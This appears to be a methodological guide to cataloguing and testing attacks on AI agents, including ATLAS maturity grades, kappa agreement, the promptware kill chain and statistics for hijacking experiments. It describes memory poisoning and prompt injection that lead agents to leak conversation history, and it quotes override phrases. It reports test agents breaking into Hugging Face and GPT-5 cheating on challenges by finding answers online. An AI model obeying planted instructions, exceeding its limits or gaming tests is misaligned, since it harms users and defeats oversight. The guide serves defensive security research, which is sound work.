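In SQL injection, an attacker enters database commands through a badly secured web page, and the database runs them. The flaw is very common, and attackers have automated tools for it. MITRE still included it in a broader technique called Exploit Public-Facing Application, because the attacker is breaking in through a flaw in exposed software and the different forms of SQL injection don't need fundamentally different detection or defences.

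MITRE didn't give SQL injection an entry just because it was common, but frequent use was one reason it separated PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, from other scripting. Another was that PowerShell had its own logs and defences. The questions therefore leave room for judgement, and Strom and colleagues admit that the choice isn't always clear, but writing down the reasons at least lets other people dispute them.

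The same questions would help the consultant. A note planted through chat has the same effect on memory as one planted through a web page, but a defender would check the user in the first case and the page's source in the second, so these could reasonably be two threats within the planting category. Planting a false address and planting a false phone number should count as one threat.

In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, Rich Harang (2025) found several such problems in a much better-known document. Harang, who works in LLM security, had contributed to the previous version of the list. He thought the entry on data and model poisoning wasn't clearly separated from the one on supply chains, and noticed that it included a case of prompt injection. He would have moved much of the entry on vectors and embeddings, which concerns the stored data a model searches, into three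 other entries. The entry on sensitive information combined leaks of training data with leaks of what users type in.

These confusions also affected the advice. For sensitive information, OWASP suggested homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data. Harang pointed out that this protects against an untrustworthy company running the model, but not against a user who extracts secrets by asking questions. He also proposed a rule for one disputed boundary, under which adding junk for the model to repeat is poisoning and trying to control its output directly and precisely is prompt injection.

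Harang praised other entries, including the one on prompt injection, and called the list a net good. Overlap alone is a weaker criticism of OWASP's list than it would be of a taxonomy, because a top ten doesn't promise that its entries never overlap, but the mismatched defences matter in either case. Harang stressed that this was one person's opinion, but it suggests a test. If he is right, people who sort real incidents with the list should repeatedly confuse the entries he named.

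### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

To run that kind of test, an author has several people sort the same incidents separately and measures inter-rater agreement, which is how often they choose the same category. Suppose two raters sort 50 incidents into the consultant's four categories, with these results:

| | Rater B: planting | Rater B: altering | Rater B: reading | Rater B: removing | Total |
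|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: planting** | 14 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| **Rater A: altering** | 6 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| **Rater A: reading** | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| **Rater A: removing** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 50 |

The raters agree on the 35 incidents along the diagonal, or 70 percent. Some of this would happen even if they never read the reports. Both use "planting" for 40 percent of incidents, so by chance alone they would both choose it 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

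1. Observed agreement is 35 ÷ 50 = 0.70.
2. Chance agreement is 0.40² + 0.30² + 0.20² + 0.10² = 0.30.
3. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) = 0.57.

The raters' kappa was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This estimate is rough because it is based on only 50 incidents, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.75.

The table is more helpful than the single number because it shows that 12 of the 15 disagreements are between planting and altering. The raters may be unsure how to classify an attack that gives the agent a false new address for a customer whose real address is already in its notes. The consultant could add a rule that the attack is altering if the old note is gone and planting if it is still there. Two new raters should then sort a new set of incidents, since the first pair has already seen these.

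Kappa can also be low even when raters mostly agree, if one category dominates. Suppose two raters each put 90 percent of incidents in the same one of two categories and agree on 90 percent of all incidents. Agreement expected by chance is then 82 percent, and kappa is only 0.44. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), which presents a scheme for grading AI agents, therefore reports other measures of agreement alongside a chance-corrected one.

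MAST, a prominent recent example, sorts 14 kinds of failure in groups of cooperating AI agents into three categories. It covers failures, not attacks. Cemri and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* from 150 traces, which are records of what the agents did and wrote. The paper reports a kappa of 0.88 for three annotators who independently labelled 15 traces. This is strong agreement, but 15 traces are too few to show whether people would agree about each of the rarer failures.

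The score also doesn't automatically apply to other uses of the taxonomy. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a study that reduced MAST to four categories and trained its annotators on practice examples. Three of them picked a primary category for each failure, and their agreement was 0.62 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Picking one primary category when several apply may simply be harder. Kappa depends on the categories, the raters, their training and the cases, so an author should report all of these with the score.

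### What high agreement can hide

Many authors now use language models as raters because reading long traces is slow and expensive. Copies of one model share the same training and will tend to misread a definition in the same way, so using five of them is closer to asking one person five times than to asking five people. Kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance but not for agreement that comes from a shared mistake. For example, five copies would agree perfectly if they all wrongly filed a planted note under "altering".

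*MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite unrelated to Huang's framework of the same name, gave three additional judge models identical inputs and failure definitions, and the models sometimes attributed the failures to different causes. Using copies of just one of these models would have hidden that disagreement.

The system in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) writes a taxonomy of failures from an agent's own traces and accepts it once four language-model annotators reach an average kappa of 0.75. The annotators compare notes as they go, so their labels aren't fully independent. The researchers state that passing this test shows that people or programs can apply the categories consistently, not that the categories are correct. They therefore compared the results with human experts' labels on a separate set of traces. Agreement was 0.682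 with the new categories and 0.516 with an existing hand-written set.

Even perfect agreement among human experts wouldn't show that categories are useful. People could sort incidents by the day of the week they were reported and hardly ever disagree. An author can also raise kappa by making the categories cruder. If the consultant merges planting and altering, the raters in the table agree on 47 of 50 incidents and kappa rises from 0.57 to 0.87. But the merged category is less useful to a developer who needs one defence against new false notes and another against changes to old ones.

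High agreement between annotators doesn't show that a taxonomy has good coverage. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) reports a check of 50 randomly chosen failures, mostly ones that developers run into while building and maintaining agent systems. The researchers judged that MAST could not express 39 of them. This is partly because MAST is based on a different sort of evidence. MAST also makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate. The judgement was hard to make, since a second way of comparing the two taxonomies gave a different answer for 14 of the 50 failures. Still, MAST's kappa of 0.88 would not have been a good reason to adopt it for this work.

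One general list may never cover every kind of system well. When Cemri and colleagues generated taxonomies for six subject areas, pairs of taxonomies shared an average of only 14 percent of their combined categories. Nickerson and colleagues suggested signs of a useful taxonomy but could offer no sure test in advance. They concluded that the only way to find out whether a taxonomy is useful may be to watch whether people use it.

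### Testing the order of an attack chain

The author of an attack chain makes a further claim, that attacks pass through the stages in the stated order. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, propose seven stages for attacks that begin with prompt injection:

1. Initial access, when the malicious text reaches the model
2. Privilege escalation, or getting the model to ignore its restrictions
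3. Reconnaissance, or finding out what the system can reach
4. Persistence, for example by staying in the agent's memory
5. Command and control, or fetching new orders from the attacker
6. Lateral movement to other systems or users
7. Action on the objective, such as stealing data

The paper covers 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and records which stages each attack included. Its table lists 22 attacks with at least four stages and none with more than five. The abstract, however, counts at least 21 attacks with four or more stages, and the introduction counts at least 15, which matches the table's total for 2025 and 2026 alone. Some stages are much better supported than others. Privilege escalation appears in most of the attacks, command and control in two, and reconnaissance in one.

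The table is useful evidence that the stages exist, but it doesn't test their order, because it would look the same if every attack had gone through the stages in reverse. Brodt and colleagues offer the chain as a tool for thinking and write that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry out several at once. With these exceptions allowed, no incident could be evidence against the sequence, and defenders can't assume that blocking one stage will prevent all the later ones.

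To test the order, a researcher could return to the original reports and note when each stage began. Initial access comes first by definition and the attacker's objective is supposed to come last, so only the five stages in between are informative. An attack with two of these gives one pair to check and an attack with three gives three, so the paper's 13 four-stage attacks and nine five-stage attacks would supply 13 + 27 = 40 pairs. If the stages came in random order, about half the pairs would match the chain.

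Even the last stage doesn't always come last. In two of the attacks, on Anthropic's Claude and on the coding agent Devin, the injected text first made the system run the attacker's code, which counts as the final stage. Ordinary malicious software then gave the attacker lasting access and remote control. Brodt and colleagues leave these later steps out of their chain because the steps took place outside the language model. That boundary is reasonable, but without it both attacks would break the sequence. Anyone testing a chain should decide which steps count before looking at their order.

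## Grading the evidence behind each threat

The categories show where a threat belongs, but not how good the evidence for it is. On the consultant's list, an attack that researchers have carried out could appear above one that the consultant only imagined, and both would look equally well supported. The consultant can fix this by grading the evidence beside each entry.

### ATLAS's three levels

MITRE keeps a second catalogue, modelled on ATT&CK, for attacks on AI systems. Its name is ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. In September 2025 MITRE added a field for "technique maturity", meaning the level of evidence behind a technique's use. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels:

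- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** the technique has worked on a realistic AI-enabled system, either in a demonstration or in a red-team exercise, where testers play the part of attackers.
- **Realized:** a real attacker has used the technique in a real-world incident against an AI-enabled system.

PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw 1-Click Remote Code Execution* illustrates the difference between the upper two levels. It reports that a security researcher showed that a single click on a malicious link could let an attacker run code through OpenClaw, an AI assistant that people run on their own devices. OpenClaw is a real product, so this is more than a laboratory result, but the record is labelled "exercise" because a researcher carried out the attack. The techniques would count as realized only if someone had used them against a victim.

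MITRE itself is the best source for the definitions. *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, insidejob's third-party copy of an ATLAS entry, defines "demonstrated" as shown "in research or controlled environments". That is close to MITRE's definition of "feasible", so a reader who relied on it could not tell whether a threat had been shown on a researcher's test agent or on a realistic system.

All three of MITRE's levels require that someone has carried out the attack. Practitioner frameworks also include threats that nobody has tried, so they need a fourth level below "feasible", which we'll call "conjectured".

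*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 6 May 2026) announced a filter that lets users sort the ATLAS matrix by maturity, presented as a way to prioritise emerging and mature threats. It also introduced monthly releases and new workflows for proposing techniques, defences and case studies, but it doesn't specify what evidence a proposal must contain. *ATLAS Data* (MITRE ATLAS, 2021) describes one check, in which the website compares an uploaded case study with a schema that defines the file's required layout. This check will catch a badly formatted file, but it would accept a well-formatted account of an attack that never happened.

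MITRE ATT&CK's *Contribute* page lists what contributors must send: a brief description of the behaviour, references or other evidence that real adversaries used it, the closest existing entries, and an explanation of how the new behaviour differs. An independent author could ask the same of anyone who proposes a new threat.

### How ATT&CK judges reports of real use

MITRE has graded evidence for longer in ATT&CK, and there it pays more attention to who knows about an attack. *MITRE ATT&CK Design and Philosophy* (2020), a later edition of the paper by Strom and colleagues, sorts evidence of use into four categories. A technique is "reported" if public sources describe real attackers using it. It is "reported, non-public" if it is publicly known but the evidence of its use is private. An "underreported" technique is probably in use, but the people who know can't say so, perhaps because they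 would reveal how they found out. A technique is "unreported" if no public or private evidence shows attackers using it, though red teams may have published research on it.

In 2020 MITRE was willing to include some unreported techniques in ATT&CK if they seemed useful and attackers seemed likely to adopt them. By July 2026 it had tightened this rule to exclude hypothetical techniques, proofs of concept that exist only in a laboratory, and techniques that only red teams have used. (A proof of concept is a demonstration that an attack can succeed at least once under stated conditions.) A technique that ATLAS grades as feasible or demonstrated would therefore not qualify for ATT&CK without evidence that a real attacker had used it.

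The two catalogues can reasonably differ on this. According to the 2020 paper, a catalogue built by ATT&CK's methods may need a lot of theoretical or red-team material in a field with few reports of real attackers, and can still be useful. AI security was such a field when ATLAS began, but this is changing. MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026) lists AI-focused techniques added in the October 2026 release, so real attackers have used them if MITRE kept to its own rule.

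MITRE isn't strict about where evidence appears. The 2020 paper accepts threat-intelligence reports, conference talks, webinars, blogs, social media, code repositories and samples of malicious software. Even a personal blog or a Twitter post will do if the information seems reliable. Leaked or classified documents won't, whoever wrote them. MITRE wants users to be able to trace each claim to a public source and judge that source themselves, and it prefers the original report to someone else's summary. It suggests six questions for judging a source:

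1. Is it consistent with itself and with other information?
2. Has it been reliable in the past?
3. Do security analysts widely use, respect and cite it?
4. Does it contain spelling or grammatical errors?
5. Is its analysis sound, with evidence, confidence levels and gaps stated, or does it make leaps?
6. Do other sources corroborate it?

The fifth and sixth questions matter most. Wide citation may only mean that a source is famous, and clean spelling is poor evidence of care now that a language model can correct anyone's prose. Corroboration counts only if the sources are independent. For example, Automation Switch's *How AI Agent Memory Gets Poisoned* and ai-era's *MITRE ATLAS* both say that attackers have targeted AI memory in the real world, but both rely on the same Microsoft report from February 2026, so they amount to one source.

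MITRE also tells analysts not to infer that an attacker used a technique unless the report says so or nothing else could explain what happened. MITRE ATT&CK's *ATT&CK Sightings* applies this to mimikatz, a program that steals passwords. Finding the program on a computer counts as seeing the tool, but not as seeing password theft unless there is evidence that someone ran it to steal passwords. Similarly, a web page that contains an instruction to poison an agent's memory doesn't prove that any agent's memory was poisoned.

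### Four threats from the example framework

The consultant could grade four of the twelve threats like this:

| Threat | Grade |
|---|---|
| A link makes an assistant remember a company as a trusted source | Realized |
| A web page plants an instruction to leak later conversations | Demonstrated |
| An attacker plants a false record through chat alone | Feasible |
| An attacker gets the agent to delete a genuine note | Conjectured |

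The evidence for the first threat is Microsoft's report, which Automation Switch quotes. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies that were intended to influence the memory of AI assistants for promotional purposes. Some arrived through links that fed a prompt to the assistant when the user clicked. Microsoft counted attempts, and the quoted passage gives no success rate. "Realized" is still fair, provided the consultant adds "attempts observed, success unknown", because MITRE's definition requires only that an attacker used the technique. Although the companies were promoting themselves, they count as attackers because they were trying to manipulate other people's assistants without the users' knowledge.

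Other people have graded the same evidence differently. ai-era lists memory poisoning as confirmed in the wild because of Microsoft's report, while PromptRiskDB, whose copy of MITRE's ATLAS data dates from May 2026, still lists it as "demonstrated". The copy may have been out of date, or MITRE may have wanted proof that an attempt succeeded. Grading takes judgement, so a second person should grade the entries independently, just as a second rater should sort incidents into categories.

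For the second threat, AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports a proof of concept by Unit 42. A compromised web page planted instructions in an agent's long-term memory. The instructions survived a restart and made the agent silently send out the user's conversation history. This closely matches the ATLAS entry on memory (reproduced in MITRE D3FEND's *Memory*), which mentions planted instructions that leak private conversations. "Demonstrated" is the right grade if Unit 42 used a realistic agent. The consultant should check this in Unit 42's own report, because a news article is the kind of summary MITRE advises against using.

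Researchers ran the third threat, MINJA, on their own test agents, which shows that it is feasible. The entry should note that the attack is much weaker against an agent that already holds legitimate memories.

The consultant cites no test or incident for the fourth threat, so it remains a conjecture. It might still be serious, because an agent that obeys the words "forget my earlier instructions" could be very easy to attack. The consultant could probably test this in an afternoon.

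ATLAS gives one grade to all manipulation of memory, but the consultant's entries are narrower, so the consultant can't copy that grade to each of them. A broad entry tends to get a high grade because one success by any route is enough. If the consultant merged the four threats into one called "memory attacks", the entry would count as realized, and readers couldn't tell that the threat of deletion is still conjecture.

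### What each grade leaves unproved

A feasible attack may never leave the laboratory, or it may become common within months. *MITRE ATT&CK Design and Philosophy* notes that adversaries have been known to adopt techniques that red teams publish, which is a reason to take such attacks seriously. AlgeriaTech describes eTAMP, a research attack from April 2026 in which viewing one manipulated product page can poison an agent's memory. Companies that already put promotional prompts in links have an obvious motive to try this. Someone who used the new ATLAS filter to hide everything below "realized" would get no warning of it.

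A demonstration on a realistic system shows that the attack has worked at least once outside a simplified test set-up, but not that criminals would use it. Researchers are rewarded for showing something new, whereas a criminal who can get the same data with a stolen password has no reason to poison an agent.

A single incident is enough for a threat to be graded "realized". Journal of Cyber Policy's *Informing Defense with Adversary Sightings* notes that ATT&CK contains over 560 behaviours seen in real attacks and that defenders can't focus on all of them. To set priorities, defenders need counts of how often each behaviour occurs, which a grade can't supply.

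A technique may also be realized for one purpose but not another. The 2020 ATT&CK paper treats SQL injection as an established way into public websites, but it found few reports of attackers using it once inside a company's network. The grade for a memory attack should likewise include the attacker's goal. Microsoft's report concerned promotion, so it isn't evidence that anyone has poisoned an agent's memory to steal medical records.

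Unreported attacks affect every grade. MITRE estimates that the vast majority of discovered incidents never become public, and some victims never discover the attack. This matters more because some kinds of attack are more likely to become public than others. Suppose two attacks happen 20 times each, and each case independently has a 1 in 10 chance of becoming public for the first attack and a 1 in 100 chance for the second. The chance that at least one case becomes public is 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88 percent for the first and 1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18 percent for the second. The first will probably be graded as realized and the second probably won't, even though they are equally common.

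The 2020 paper describes an example of such uneven evidence. There were fewer reports of sustained attacks on Linux and Mac systems than on Windows, so MITRE accepted looser evidence for them. Something similar probably applies to AI agents. Microsoft could search for manipulative links across services that huge numbers of people use, but hardly anyone outside a hospital would learn that its internal agent had been poisoned. An attack on hospital agents may therefore get a low grade only because nobody was looking for it.

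Grades also tend only to rise, which is another version of Herley's ratchet. All three of MITRE's definitions concern what has happened at some point, so a technique keeps the grade "realized" even after developers have fixed the weakness behind it. The author can limit the problem by recording the date and the affected software versions, and by adding a note when a later test shows that the attack no longer works. MITRE does something similar with retired ATT&CK entries, which it removes from the main website but keeps in its data.

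### Research attacks and real attackers

A catalogue based mostly on research could prepare defenders for the wrong attacks, as Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, before the current wave of AI agents. Much research at the time used gradients, which show how to change an input slightly so that a model misjudges it. Drawing on three industry case studies, they argued that actual attackers got past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security teams had therefore not prioritised defences against sophisticated ones.

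Microsoft's findings about memory fit this pattern. MINJA needs carefully designed queries, while the companies Microsoft caught used links, prompts hidden in content, and text they persuaded users to paste in. They wanted publicity, a much more mundane goal than most of those in the research. Someone who designed a filter around the published attacks might not think to block "remember this company as a trusted source", because it looks like an ordinary preference.

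But the gap may be smaller than it looks, because simple attacks may be overrepresented among the known cases. Microsoft could find promotional prompts because they were in links and documents. An attacker who poisons one company's agent through chat leaves no such public evidence.

There is far more data on criminals who use AI than on criminals who attack it, and the two are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and maps what they did onto ATT&CK. This is good evidence about how attackers use a model, at least those Anthropic caught. It can't raise the grade of any threat on the consultant's list, since a criminal who asks a model to write malicious software hasn't attacked the model's memory.

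### When a grade has to change

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025, lists rogue agents, meaning agents that act outside the limits their operators set. Suppose an author had graded this threat as feasible at the time, based on laboratory tests. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The old grade is now clearly too low, but it is less clear that the threat meets ATLAS's definition of realized.

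The break-in began in a test, but it was a real-world incident because Hugging Face was outside the test and had not agreed to take part. It is less clear whether there was a threat actor. The term normally refers to people or groups with hostile aims, and OpenAI was not trying to attack Hugging Face. The case fits if the agents count as the threat actor, but MITRE's three definitions don't settle whether they do. The target must also be an AI-enabled system, and whether it was depends on which of Hugging Face's systems is meant, since a company can host AI models on ordinary servers.

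ATLAS grades also fit the OWASP entry poorly because they apply to techniques, while "rogue agent" describes an attacker. An investigator could grade each step of the break-in, but those grades would not apply to the OWASP entry. ai-era compares the two documents and finds that ATLAS only partly covers rogue agents.

Read strictly, the definition doesn't fit, but it would be absurd to leave the threat at "feasible" after agents had broken into a real company. It would be better to record separately whether the event happened outside a test and whether a human attacker was behind it. The author's entry could read "Occurred outside a test, July 2026; one case; no human attacker." This gives the reader more information than "realized" would, without predicting how often such events will happen.

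The author should publish the change with a new version number and keep the old grade visible. ATT&CK's numbering is a good model. New examples and references for a technique raise the second part of its version number, such as from 1.0 to 1.1, while a change of name or scope raises the first part, to 2.0. Adding the July break-in as an example would be a minor change, but redefining "realized" to include events without a human attacker would be a major one, and the author would then have to regrade every other entry.

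## Testing whether an attack works and a control protects

The deletion threat on the consultant's list is still a conjecture, but anyone with a test agent and a small budget for model use can test it. Most of the effort goes into decisions made before the first run, because a tester who defines success after seeing the results can nearly always choose a definition that the results meet.

### A small experiment

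The plan has six steps:

1. State what the attacker knows and can reach. Here the attacker controls one web page that the agent will read, knows that the agent can edit its notes, and can't see them.
2. Fix the system. The consultant records the exact model version, the date, the agent's instructions, the notes already in memory, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's output is.
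3. Define success. The attack succeeds if a customer's delivery address is missing from the stored notes when the session ends.
4. Include a baseline, in which the agent reads the same page without the malicious instruction.
5. Repeat the runs, with 30 attacked and 30 baseline sessions, each starting from a fresh copy of the memory.
6. Report every attempt, including runs that crashed and wordings that the consultant tried and dropped.

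An attack can succeed more than three times as often on one version of a model as on another. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences and found that 73.6 percent didn't identify their models precisely enough for others to reproduce the results. They also tried to extract a secret key from several dated versions of OpenAI's models, with 1,000 attempts on each. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo gave up the key in 4.63 percent of attempts and a later one in 16.11 percent, so a reader who sees only the name "GPT-3.5 Turbo" can't tell which rate applies. Models that people download vary too, because distributors often compress them by storing their numbers less precisely. One copy of CodeLlama 7b leaked the key in 18 percent of attempts when uncompressed and in 70 percent at the heaviest compression.

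For a memory attack, the consultant can check success by looking at the stored notes. This is safer than reading the agent's reply, since an agent can delete a note without mentioning it. But even an exact check can count the wrong thing. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* gives one example from capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to break into a system and find a hidden string. On one set of 40 challenges, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a challenge by finding the answer online. The consultant should therefore read the records of successful runs to make sure that the attack caused the deletion.

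The baseline also shows how often the same result occurs without an attack. If an agent that tidies its own notes deletes the address in 4 of 30 ordinary sessions, then 6 deletions in 30 attacked sessions would be very weak evidence that the attack works. A test of a defence also needs a simple alternative for comparison. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) re-examined a neural network for finding flaws in code and showed that a basic linear classifier did better on the same data.

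### How much a count can show

Suppose the address survives all 30 attacked runs. If the attack's true success rate is p, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. The highest rate that would still produce this result 5 percent of the time comes from solving (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 0.095

So the consultant can claim, with 95 percent confidence, only that the attack works less than about 10 percent of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates this limit, so lowering it to 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a success.

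An attack success rate of 10 percent is serious if the attacker can keep trying. Over 25 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or 93 percent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes an experiment with repeated attempts at five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 percent with one attempt and 80 percent with 25. If each attempt had independently had a 57 percent chance of success, practically all the attacks would have succeeded within 25 tries, so some cases must have been much harder than others. CAISI recommends reporting each task separately, partly because a theft that rarely works can matter more than a harmless email that usually gets sent.

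A single published success is also hard to interpret, because readers often don't know how many failures came before it. An attack that works on average once in 500 attempts has an 86 percent chance of working at least once in 1,000. One success proves that the attack is feasible, but it doesn't show whether the attack works usually or almost never.

Reporting only whether an attack ever succeeded can hide large differences between models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 percent depending on the model.

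When some runs succeed and others fail, the tester should give a range for the true success rate. The usual 95 percent range is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n is the number of runs. After 0 successes in 30 runs, this range has no width, as if the tester had proved that the attack never works. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of tests with known true rates. With 100 questions per test, the 95 percent ranges contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time, and less often on smaller tests.

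Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, and free software calculates both. For an observed rate p, with z = 1.96, the Wilson interval has:

- centre (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)
- half-width z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 0 successes in 30, the interval runs from 0 to 11 percent. Its upper end is slightly higher than the earlier limit because the interval allows for error in both directions.

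### Three in ten and six in ten

Expensive tests often have few runs, even when governments pay for them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones and estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish the 32-step attack on it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10.

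Results of 3 in 10 and 6 in 10 don't show that the newer version is twice as good, because their Wilson intervals overlap widely. The interval runs from about 11 to 60 percent for 3 in 10 and from about 31 to 83 percent for 6 in 10.

Two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is statistically significant, so the two versions need to be compared directly. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.37, which means that two equally good versions would often differ by this much by chance. AISI would need about 40 runs of each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 30 and 60 percent.

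AISI had another reason to think the newer version was stronger, because it was also the first model to finish a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI also counts the steps completed in each attempt. The earlier version averaged 22 of 32 steps, against 16 for the next-best model at the time. Counting steps gives more information per run than recording a pass or fail, which is useful when runs are expensive.

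All these calculations assume that the runs are independent. If the consultant runs one malicious web page 30 times, the result describes that page and may not apply to others. Running 10 pages 30 times each is better, but it isn't equivalent to 300 independent runs. If half the variation in outcomes comes from differences between pages, those 300 runs carry as much information as about 19 independent ones (300 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.5)). Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction for runs clustered in this way also fails in small tests, and they prefer a Bayesian model that includes the clusters. The consultant can reduce the problem by writing more pages and running each one fewer times.

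### Testing the memory filter

To test the filter, the consultant should run the same attacks on the same agent with the filter on and off. This measures protection against people who don't know about the filter, so the consultant also needs an adaptive attacker who knows about it.

Attacks developed for a particular model can succeed far more often than existing ones. When CAISI tested agents built on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack hijacked them 11 percent of the time. Testers from CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks for that model, using some of the tasks in a simulated workplace, and tried them on others they had set aside. The strongest new attack worked 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also succeeded in three other simulated settings. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any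 Progress* that the original evaluations of some published defences overestimated their robustness.

A small team can test a filter by asking a colleague who didn't design it to spend two days trying to beat it. Arp and colleagues recommend giving test attackers full knowledge of the system where possible, following Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. The team should report how long the colleague spent and how many attempts they made, since failing to beat the filter in two days is much weaker evidence that it works than failing in two months.

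With 200 attempts in each condition, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Attacks written before the filter | Attacks adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter off | 120 of 200 (60%) | 118 of 200 (59%) |
| Filter on | 10 of 200 (5%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |

The filter lowers the success rate of the adapted attacks by 14 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 24. That benefit might justify installing a cheap filter, but the first column alone would suggest that the filter had almost solved the problem. The adapted attacks do better only when the filter is on, so they aren't simply stronger in general.

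The consultant also has to measure how much useful work the filter blocks. Suppose the filter rejects 40 of 500 genuine notes, or 8 percent, with a Wilson interval of 6 to 11 percent. The testable version of the consultant's claim was that the filter would halve the number of poisoned records and reject no more than 5 percent of genuine ones. This filter fails the second condition, and it meets the first only against attackers who don't know about it. The consultant should also give the agent ordinary tasks that depend on its memory, with the filter on and off, because losing one allergy note could do more harm than losing 20 notes about fonts.

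Test data usually contains a far higher proportion of attacks than normal use does. Suppose 1 note in 1,000 is poisoned, and the filter catches 95 percent of these while rejecting 8 percent of genuine notes. Out of 100,000 notes, it will stop 95 poisoned ones and about 8,000 genuine ones. An employee who reviews the rejected notes will find about one attack in every 85, and may soon stop looking carefully. Arp and colleagues call ignoring this difference in attack rates the base rate fallacy.

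### Common faults

Arp and colleagues looked for ten faults in 30 papers that used machine learning for security, all from leading conferences over the previous decade. Every paper had at least three. That review predates the current generation of language models, but the problem has persisted. Evertz and colleagues later looked for nine faults, some of them new, in 72 papers and found at least one in each.

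A common mistake is testing a system on cases too similar to those used to tune it. To measure the effect, Evertz and colleagues trained models to detect flaws in code and added a fifth of the test cases to the training data. This raised the models' F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11. The consultant would make a similar mistake by trying several filter thresholds on the 200 test attacks and reporting the best result. Splitting the attacks at random wouldn't fully solve this if many are rewordings of one another, so each type of attack should go entirely into either the tuning set or the test set.

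Similar cases can also get into a commercial model's original training data, where the tester can't see them. Evertz and colleagues suspected that this had affected many papers, but when they asked seven models to complete 100 code functions and 100 developers' notes from a popular test set, no model reproduced any of them. Leakage is still possible, but this finding is a reason to check for it before dismissing a result. Testers can avoid most of the problem by using test cases written after the model's training data ends.

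Sometimes the test contains an accidental shortcut. Arp and colleagues trained detectors of malicious Android apps on harmless apps from Google's store and malicious ones from Chinese stores. One of the strongest signs of a harmless app was Google's own web address, so detection partly depended on where apps came from. When all the apps came from Google's store, one detector caught 85 percent of the malicious ones instead of 96 percent, though its overall accuracy fell only from 99.4 to 98.0 percent. The consultant's filter could learn the same kind of shortcut if every poisoned note in the test came from a web page and every genuine one came from chat.

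Using a language model as the only judge of success causes other errors. Rando and colleagues explain that many such judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. Attackers can also manipulate the judge. A defence that filters output in much the same way as the judge can get a nearly perfect score while missing the same cases the judge misses. Evertz and colleagues recommend having people check a large enough sample of the judge's decisions and reporting the level of agreement. The deletion test avoids most of these problems because a program can check whether the address is still there.

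A test system may also differ from the systems people use. Evertz and colleagues found that almost half of the papers they reviewed applied results from particular models to others without enough evidence. AISI is more careful about its simulated networks, which have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. It concludes that Claude Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once the model has access, but AISI can't say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. A consultant who tests an agent with an empty memory needs a similar caveat, because poisoning was much less effective against agents that already held legitimate records.

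If the consultant has the budget to attack only one model, a robust one is the better choice. In the hijacking contest, CAISI found that attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but the reverse wasn't true. An attack that fails on a weak model is therefore probably not worth much more of the budget.

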